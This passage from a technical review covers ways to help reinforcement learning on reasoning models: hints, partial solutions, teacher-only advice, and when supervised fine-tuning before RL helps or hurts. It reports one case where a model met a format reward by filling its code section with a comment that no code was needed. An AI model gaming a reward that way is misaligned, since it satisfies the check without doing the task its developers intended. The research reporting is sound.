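The best results came from going from three examples to two and then straight to none. Ye and colleagues also tried adding a one-example stage before the last stage, but the 7-billion-parameter model did far worse with it. The model scored 20.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 75.4% on the shorter schedule, and 26.8% on 2Wiki, where questions need facts from several articles, compared with 53.6%.

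After training on the longer schedule, the model finished more than 80% of questions within two rounds of searching. Ye and colleagues suggest that the one-example stage reduced the help too early and encouraged the model to stop searching too soon.

I doubt that this is the main reason. The same model scored 40.8% on TriviaQA before any training, when it answered without searching. Stopping after two searches doesn't explain why the trained model scored only half that. The schedules don't fit the explanation very well either, because the one that worked removed the last two examples at once.

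The longer schedule may also have left the model writing its answers in a form that the scorer rejected. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, and the untrained model's score fell from 40.8% to 18.5% when it was prompted to reason first. The extra stage may also have left less training data for the final one, since each stage uses its own share of the questions.

Ye and colleagues appear to have run each schedule once. Reinforcement-learning runs can differ widely by chance, so one run of each schedule can't show whether the extra stage caused the drop, or why. Repeating both schedules several times would show whether the difference is real, and testing the model after every stage would show when the drop happened. For now, developers should probably test the model each time they reduce the examples, and shouldn't conclude from this result that gradual fading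 is worse than abrupt fading.

### Starting partway through a solution

Examples of how to search don't help much with a mathematics problem that the model can't solve. If the developer has a correct solution, the prompt can include the first part of it and the model can write the rest. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes all five in about one attempt in 3,000. If the prompt contains the first four, it succeeds in one attempt in five, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from.

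*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the amount of help to each problem. It first samples eight unaided rollouts. If any is correct, it uses the group for an ordinary GRPO update. If all eight fail, it adds the first half of a stronger model's solution to the prompt and samples again. It then lengthens the hint if every rollout still fails and shortens it if every rollout succeeds, until some rollouts succeed and others fail.

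This is close to least-to-most prompting in teaching children. The hints fade without a schedule, because the model stops receiving them for problems it has learned to solve. Over 300 training steps, the software used expert solutions for 36.7% of the examples in NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, and for 19.1% of the examples in MATH, an easier collection.

| Model and dataset | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO with hints |
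| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

The hints did much better than both other methods in only one of the four cases. In the other three, they roughly tied with the better of the two. But the hints were at or near the top in every case, while the better of the other two methods varied.

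Hints should help most on problems the model almost never solves. Zhang and colleagues collected 500 problems that the 3-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in three attempts even after SFT, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. The model learned little from GRPO, SFT or the two combined. With hints, accuracy on the test problems rose steadily.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how part of a solution can help a learner that can't imitate all of it. Imagine a solver that moves one step left or right at random along a line, starting at 0, and earns a reward only if it reaches 100. That typically takes on the order of 10,000 steps. An expert gets there in jumps of ten, which the solver can't copy. But if the solver starts at 90, the expert's last stop before 100, it usually needs only about 100 steps. It can then start at 80, find its way to 90 and repeat the route it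 already knows. Joining ten such pieces gives it a complete route of roughly 1,000 steps, using only moves it can make.

A model can't always finish a real problem, even when given most of an expert's solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model might fail to reach the answer even with the full solution in the prompt, because it can't follow the argument.

### From aided to unaided problems

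In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) use hints that never get shorter. They chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once before RL training. If no opening worked, they used a random one that covered less than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with GRPO on an equal mix of problems with the opening and the same problems without it. The updates applied only to the text the model wrote, so it was not trained to reproduce the human-written opening.

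The success rate on these problems was very low but not zero. In a later test, the untrained model got 0.57% of its attempts right. At that rate, 128 attempts at a problem would all fail nearly half the time.

The table shows percentages for unaided attempts. HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, is generally harder than AIME. The contest scores are for a single attempt.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
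| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Both sets, with openings for the hard ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

When training included only hard problems, the openings raised the share of those problems the model could solve within 16 attempts by nearly ten points, but raised its success on a single attempt by only two. The model had trained on these problems, so it might have learned some of the answers without becoming better at mathematics, which makes the contests a better test of general skill. The openings improved the HMMT score in both pairs of runs, but made no real difference on AIME once the training included 1,000 easy problems.

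In the fourth row of the table, adding easy problems cut the model's success on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. This counts against curricula that rely on easy problems to teach a model to solve hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference. The model uses the same parameters for all the problems and earns rewards on the easy ones from the start, so training improves its performance on those first, at the expense of the hard ones. Less practice on each hard problem could also have contributed, but the run with openings split practice among at least as many other problems and reached 14.0%.

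They also rewarded randomness in the model's choice of tokens to make it explore more. The model solved few additional problems, and the randomness grew out of control.

### Why the help carries over

Practice with a supplied opening can improve unaided attempts, even though the model never learns to write the opening. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to finish from a useful intermediate point, and can then succeed whenever it happens to get near that point on its own. Suppose an unaided attempt gets there 1% of the time and succeeds from there 2% of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.02%. If guided practice raises the success rate from that point to 50%, the overall rate becomes 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts then rises from about 0.16% to 3.9%, and reward can begin to strengthen the steps that lead to the useful point.

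This doesn't work if the opening contains an idea that the model would never have by itself. But reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model might restate the opening or work it out again in its own words. That would give it practice at points closer to the start of the problem, which it has a better chance of reaching without help.

Qu and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction that accompanied the partial solution. They usually told the model to study the partial solution and continue it, but in this test they told it not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any of it. The model then solved more problems with the partial solution but fewer without it. That looks a lot like prompt dependence in people, although the trainer hadn't reduced the help in either case. The result supports their explanation, but the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning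 in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that after they trained a model on problems with 40% of the solution in the prompt, it also did better on problems with no part of the solution in the prompt.

A fixed opening may be enough only for models that already revise their own work. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier method by Amani and colleagues that was meant for models that write short solutions and had to adjust the length of the opening during training. They also expect that hints won't be enough for some problems, because those problems require knowledge the model doesn't have.

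### Choosing a behavior with an instruction

An instruction in the prompt can also make a model produce a behavior often enough for that behavior to be rewarded. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of about 30,000 mathematics problems, giving each copy a different instruction: to reason step by step, make a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that didn't exist. Half of the reward was for correct answers and half for putting the requested kind of text in a marked section.

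Before training, all five instructions lowered the model's average score on five tests, which was 40.6% without them. After training, the average was highest for the nonexistent examples (47.6%), followed by ordinary reasoning (47.0%), and lowest for recalling knowledge (44.0%). The difference between the top two is too small to mean much, particularly since one of the tests was AIME, which has few questions. But recalling knowledge went from the best of the five before training to the worst after it, so an instruction's effect before training was a poor guide to its effect afterward.

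In four of the five models, training increased the requested behavior more than it did in any other model. For instance, the model told to plan wrote numbered lists of steps and then carried them out. The exception was the model told to use nonexistent examples, which came to reason much like the first model. Because the format reward changed along with the instruction, the experiment can't separate the effect of prompting a behavior from the effect of rewarding it.

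Rewarding the format also had an odd effect on the model told to write code. It often solved the problem in ordinary language and then filled the code section with a comment saying that no code was necessary. The format was correct, but the model had not used code to solve the problem, as the researchers wanted.

The planning instruction failed on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model learned only to produce the right format, and its score on a set of MATH problems fell from 49.4% to zero. Once every rollout earned only the format reward, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. With the ordinary reasoning instruction, the score fell less, to 28.4%. A small model probably needs an instruction that asks for something it already does fairly well.

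### Help that only the teacher sees

The help can also go only to a stronger model that writes demonstrations, not to the student. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLToolBench* with models that build and improve machine-learning programs. They gave the models a library of 67 diagnostic tools, which can check for problems like missing data or a badly scaled input. A run counted as a success if it improved on the starting program by more than 10%, with a small minimum gain.

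The diagnostic tools helped Gemini 3.6 Flash only when its prompt also included advice on which tools to call and how to respond to the results. It succeeded in 65.2% of runs without the tools, 61.2% with the tools alone, and 74.4% with both the tools and the advice.

Yu and colleagues had a language model write this advice for each of 80 training tasks, using the reference solution. They put the advice in Gemini's prompt and collected 100 attempts at each task. After filtering the attempts, they removed the advice and fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the task, Gemini's actions and the tools' output. The Qwen models therefore learned to take those actions without the advice. It didn't have to be faded out, because it was never in their prompts.

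The advice described how to investigate the task without giving away the solution, which was probably important. If it had specified the exact change, the demonstrations might have shown Gemini making the right change for no visible reason, and a student trained on them without the advice would have learned to guess. With advice about what to check, the reason for each change appears in the tools' output, which the student can also see.

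With the diagnostic tools available, SFT raised the success rate of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 35.6% to 44.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.2%. Demonstrations collected with the tools and advice outperformed those collected without the tools by 5.2 points for this model and 13.2 points for one with 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the demonstrations' other contents.

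They also used hidden information during reinforcement learning. For each tool call the student made, a frozen copy of the model calculated how probable the call was with and without summaries of correct solutions in its prompt. The call earned a bonus if the summaries made it more probable and a penalty if they made it less probable. The student never saw the summaries. The larger model reached 69.2%, but would have reached 48.0% with rewards only for the final result. When the researchers shuffled the bonuses and penalties among tool calls of the same kind on the same task, the model still reached 59.2%, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the right calls.

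## When supervised warm-up harms the reinforcement learning that follows

Supervised fine-tuning can raise a model's score and still leave it less able to improve through reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a model on the same mathematics solutions for either two or 32 epochs (passes through all the examples). The 32-epoch version scored slightly higher than the two-epoch version before reinforcement learning and about two points lower after it.

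### Two epochs or 32

The researchers trained EvoLM-4B, a small base model whose pretraining text left out the test problems, on 100,000 worked examples. They kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay, which normally stops parameters from growing too large. This isolated the effect of training time but made the overtraining more severe than most developers would allow. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO.

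| Measure | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt (pass@1) | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Gain on MATH-500 from several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Average score before reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average score after reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 14.9% |

The average scores give equal weight to a group of five mathematics tests and a group of three tests of science and general knowledge. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so the 32-epoch version's lead of 0.6 points is three problems. With several attempts at each problem, the 32-epoch version solved 27.0% and the two-epoch version solved 30.5%.

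Token entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over every possible next token, and *p* is the probability the model gives it. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%. A 95.5% to 4.5% split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.184, and a 99.64% to 0.36% split has about 0.024. Real responses mix many near-certain tokens with a few open choices, so these splits only illustrate the averages in the table.

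### Why a confident model learns less

Suppose a solution reaches a point where the less likely token leads to a better method. If that token has a 4.5% probability, at least one rollout in a group of eight will take it about 31% of the time. At the overtrained model's 0.36%, that falls to about 3%. The reward would favor the better method in either case, but the overtrained model produces far fewer rollouts that use it. A confident model's rollouts also tend to resemble each other, so they are more likely to all succeed or all fail, and such a group provides no training signal for GRPO.

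Liu and colleagues found that the overtrained model's parameters moved less during reinforcement learning, even though its gradients, which are used to calculate the change to each parameter, were larger throughout. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the model received a weaker training signal. The software capped the overall size of each gradient and used an optimizer that scales updates by the size of recent gradients, so a larger gradient need not produce a larger change. If successive gradients also pointed in conflicting directions, the changes would partly cancel out. This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

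The researchers call the problem a loss of plasticity. They define plasticity as a fine-tuned model's ability to improve through later reward, so the term describes the failure without explaining it. They also found that 32 epochs of fine-tuning had moved a small subset of parameters very far from their base-model values. Reinforcement learning changed the parameters much less, so it was unlikely to reverse those changes.

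### Moving the model back toward its base

If the parameters have moved too far, moving them partway back should help. Liu and colleagues tried this by averaging each parameter of the 32-epoch version with its value in the base model, which halves every change that fine-tuning made.

The researchers then restored some of the model's neurons, its small computing units, to their values in the base model. To choose which ones, they found the tokens where fine-tuning had changed the model's uncertainty most and estimated which neurons contributed most to its confidence there. Most of these tokens were logical connectives, where a solution can change direction, so it makes sense to restore some uncertainty there.

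| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, averaged and partly reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The repaired model started with the lowest score and finished with the highest. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0%, so most of the recovery came from that step. The extra half point from resetting neurons could be luck, because the researchers compared several settings for each step on the same tests they used for the final results, apparently with one training run per setting.

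On mathematics, the repaired model averaged 19.7%, no better than the 20.0% of the model stopped early, after two epochs. The repair's advantage came from the other three tests. It may be most useful to someone who has only an overtrained model and its base, since a developer who saved an earlier version could start from that.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent. After training on retail tasks, the moderately fine-tuned version completed 78.3% of retail test tasks, the overtrained version 70.3%, and the repaired version 77.0%. On airline tasks, the overtrained version scored highest, at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderate version and 17.5% for the repaired one, which suggests that overtraining doesn't hurt every skill equally. The repaired version's retail score contradicts the paper's claim that it matched or exceeded the moderate version on both kinds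 of task.

### Why the score after fine-tuning misleads

In the EvoLM experiment, a developer who chose the starting point with the highest score would have picked the wrong one. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that this problem is common in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and identified two ways to raise the score after SFT without a matching gain after reinforcement learning.

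Repeating the same examples during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can raise a model's score at the end of SFT without improving its score after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving during SFT for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving with more than two. When Llama3-8B was trained on varied, unrepeated examples instead of repeated ones, it scored about 5% lower on MATH-500 after SFT but almost 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

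Some repetition still helped, so a rule of showing each example only once would be too strict. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The other way is to choose short solutions. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises. But they seem to teach less of the reasoning that reinforcement learning can build on, and models trained on the shortest solutions ended with lower scores than models trained on randomly chosen ones.

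SFT also raised Qwen3-4B's score substantially, yet in several runs the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the same model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The choice of examples mattered here too. Training on the shortest solutions didn't help, but training on the longest ones improved the final result, and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short solutions produced the best Qwen3 model in the study.

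### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues propose judging a fine-tuned model by its loss on held-out solutions, which are of the same kind as its training examples but weren't used in training. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

This measure penalizes overconfidence that an ordinary test score can miss. With the two splits from before, the more confident model's loss is only about 0.04 lower when the next token is the favored one, but it is 5.6 instead of 3.1 when the next token is the alternative. Its average loss is therefore higher if the alternative appears in more than about one in 60 such choices in the held-out text. The two models could still get nearly the same test score because both favor the same token.

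Their other predictor is pass@k with a large *k*, here 64. Imagine two models that each solve 20% of problems on a single attempt. One always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is still 20%. The other has a 20% chance on every problem, so its pass@64 is almost 100%. With groups of 16 rollouts, GRPO learns nothing from the first model, but about 97% of the second model's groups contain both a success and a failure.

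The researchers sampled 256 attempts from the model at each problem and calculated pass@64 from the number of successes. A problem the model solved only once gets a pass@64 of 25%, because a random selection of 64 of the 256 attempts has a one-in-four chance of including the success.

The table shows how well each measure ranked the fine-tuned models by their final scores. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

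| What varied | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of SFT | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of SFT | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of solutions. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones partly because they differ from its training data.

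The researchers also used each measure to predict the final scores themselves. When the amount of SFT varied, held-out loss explained 88% of the variation in final scores for Llama and 79% for Mistral, while the score after SFT explained 57% and 29%.

These are large improvements, but each row of the table rests on only 10 to 17 models, so a gap like the one between 0.78 and 0.92 could shrink considerably with more data. The test also excluded Qwen3 because its final scores were too close together, so the predictors weren't tested on the model for which fine-tuning had most clearly been harmful.

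### Choosing when to stop

Kang and colleagues suggest a practical way to use both measures. A developer saves several versions of the model during SFT and discards any version that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. The developer calculates pass@64 for the rest and starts reinforcement learning from the one with the highest result. Sampling each problem at least 64 times takes a lot of compute when solutions are long, but a single reinforcement-learning run in the study took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs.

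In the EvoLM experiment, the gain from several attempts would have helped identify the better version to use for reinforcement learning. The two-epoch version solved more problems than the 32-epoch version with more than one attempt. A third version with even less fine-tuning solved only 9.7% of problems on one attempt and 23.4% with several, so stopping as early as possible isn't the right choice either.

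Scores on unfamiliar kinds of problems are a less reliable guide to when to stop SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes one study in which these scores rose and then fell as SFT continued, and another in which they fell and then recovered, so a developer who stopped at the first drop might stop too soon.

The same survey explains some of the conflicting advice about how long to fine-tune. Studies that recommend many epochs mostly evaluated the model right after SFT, while studies that looked at later reinforcement learning tended to favor early checkpoints. Both recommendations can be right, because a model released straight after SFT doesn't need to retain the varied responses that reinforcement learning would select from.

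### When reward alone does better

Even a carefully chosen stopping point may not help if the examples are bad. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer questions about videos. They compared reinforcement learning alone with reinforcement learning preceded by a cold start on Video-R1-CoT, an existing dataset of written reasoning followed by answers.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
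| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

The model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning scored 2.9 to 6.9 points lower on all three tests than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also scored lower than the original model on all three. Reinforcement learning recovered only a small part of the points lost in SFT, and none on VideoMMMU.

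Liu, Zhuge and colleagues think the harm came from low-quality reasoning in the examples, which distorted a model that was already strong. They point out that written reasoning about videos often contains errors and that good examples are expensive to collect. They dropped the cold start and used a detailed prompt to get the format they wanted.

The kind of example may have mattered as much as its quality. Many questions about videos depend on seeing something correctly, and a long explanation gives the model more chances to go wrong. In the paper's tests, three existing video models usually did slightly better on VideoMME when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. One model correctly identified the last move of a dance when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it described a leap that wasn't in the video and chose the wrong answer.

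The results fit this hypothesis reasonably well. VideoMMMU, which includes science problems that need calculation, was the test on which existing models benefited most consistently from reasoning in words and on which SFT did the least damage. Fine-tuning on accurate explanations of the same length would help distinguish between the two hypotheses, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

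### Weak and strong starting models

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used more carefully checked examples and got a different result. They trained four models on mathematics problems with images, using example solutions that larger Qwen models had written and that had passed a filter. They then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and samples others to replace them.

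| Model | Score before training | Benefit of SFT before GRPO | Benefit of SFT before DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | +4.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | +3.4 points | +1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | +1.0 point | −0.1 points |

The benefit generally shrank as the starting score rose. Yu, He and colleagues attribute this to the base rate, since SFT gives a weak model more successes to reward. DAPO's extra sampling didn't solve the problem for the weakest model, whose average rose only from 30.3% to 31.0% with DAPO alone but reached 38.0% with SFT first.

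However, some of the example solutions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the four models. It was therefore trained partly on its own outputs, which would limit the benefit of SFT whatever the model's base rate. Examples from a much better teacher might still have helped it.

The comparison with *VideoAuto-R1* is useful because both teams trained Qwen2.5-VL. SFT on filtered solutions from closely related models made little difference to the strongest model's final score in one study, while SFT on the video dataset lowered scores by several points in the other. A high base rate can explain why a cold start doesn't help, but not why it causes lasting damage. The content of the examples better explains the damage, although the tasks also differed.

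### The case for fine-tuning first

Despite the harmful cases, SFT followed by reinforcement learning remains the usual order. Many researchers have tried to improve on it with mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation and reward in one stage, for example by placing expert solutions among the model's own rollouts. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that software bugs and poor settings had weakened the SFT used in comparisons where several of these methods appeared to win.

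The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first part. With a batch split into eight, the model would have learned from an eighth of the examples. A smaller bug, in other software, gave some tokens too much weight when averaging the losses. Fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%.

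After the fixes, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2% for the best mixed-policy method. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining included much less mathematics, the averages on a smaller set of tests were 43.7% and 21.5%. After SFT, Llama started reinforcement learning with about 60% of the available reward, while the mixed-policy methods started near zero and improved slowly.

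This is strong evidence that a proper cold start helps a model with a low base rate. The examples were also good, since the dataset's creators had removed solutions that an answer checker marked as wrong. But Limozin and colleagues didn't compare their models with reinforcement learning alone, so the study doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed the cold start.

They also found that too little fine-tuning can hurt performance. When they copied another team's settings, which included a learning rate one-tenth as high, the score after SFT fell by 5.5 points. Some reports that SFT is ineffective may therefore come from SFT runs that barely changed the model.

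The smaller bug was still present in LLaMA-Factory, another training program, in April 2026. Kang and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory, as did Liu and colleagues for their mathematics experiment, so the bug may have slightly affected their results. It probably doesn't explain them, because fixing it changed scores by less than a point in Limozin and colleagues' tests, and it would have affected every fine-tuned version within each study.

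### Conditions for help and harm

In their survey, Yu, Guo and colleagues conclude that SFT before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions. Several of them also ran the study of the four Qwen models, so the survey isn't an independent check on that study's results. A cold start helps most when the model rarely succeeds and there are correct solutions it can follow. If the model already succeeds often, as R1-Zero's base model did, a cold start helps less, and poor examples can do more harm than good.

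SFT may not help even when the base rate is low, because a weak model may be unable to imitate a strong model's reasoning. That may be why SFT hurt the smaller model in *BREAD* on the harder set of problems. The length of SFT matters at every base rate, since training too long, even on good examples, can leave the model with too few alternatives for RL to explore.

A developer can check whether a cold start is worthwhile by also running reinforcement learning on the base model and comparing the results. This comparison revealed the harm in both the Qwen3 and the video experiments. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score, so both runs need to continue until their scores level off.
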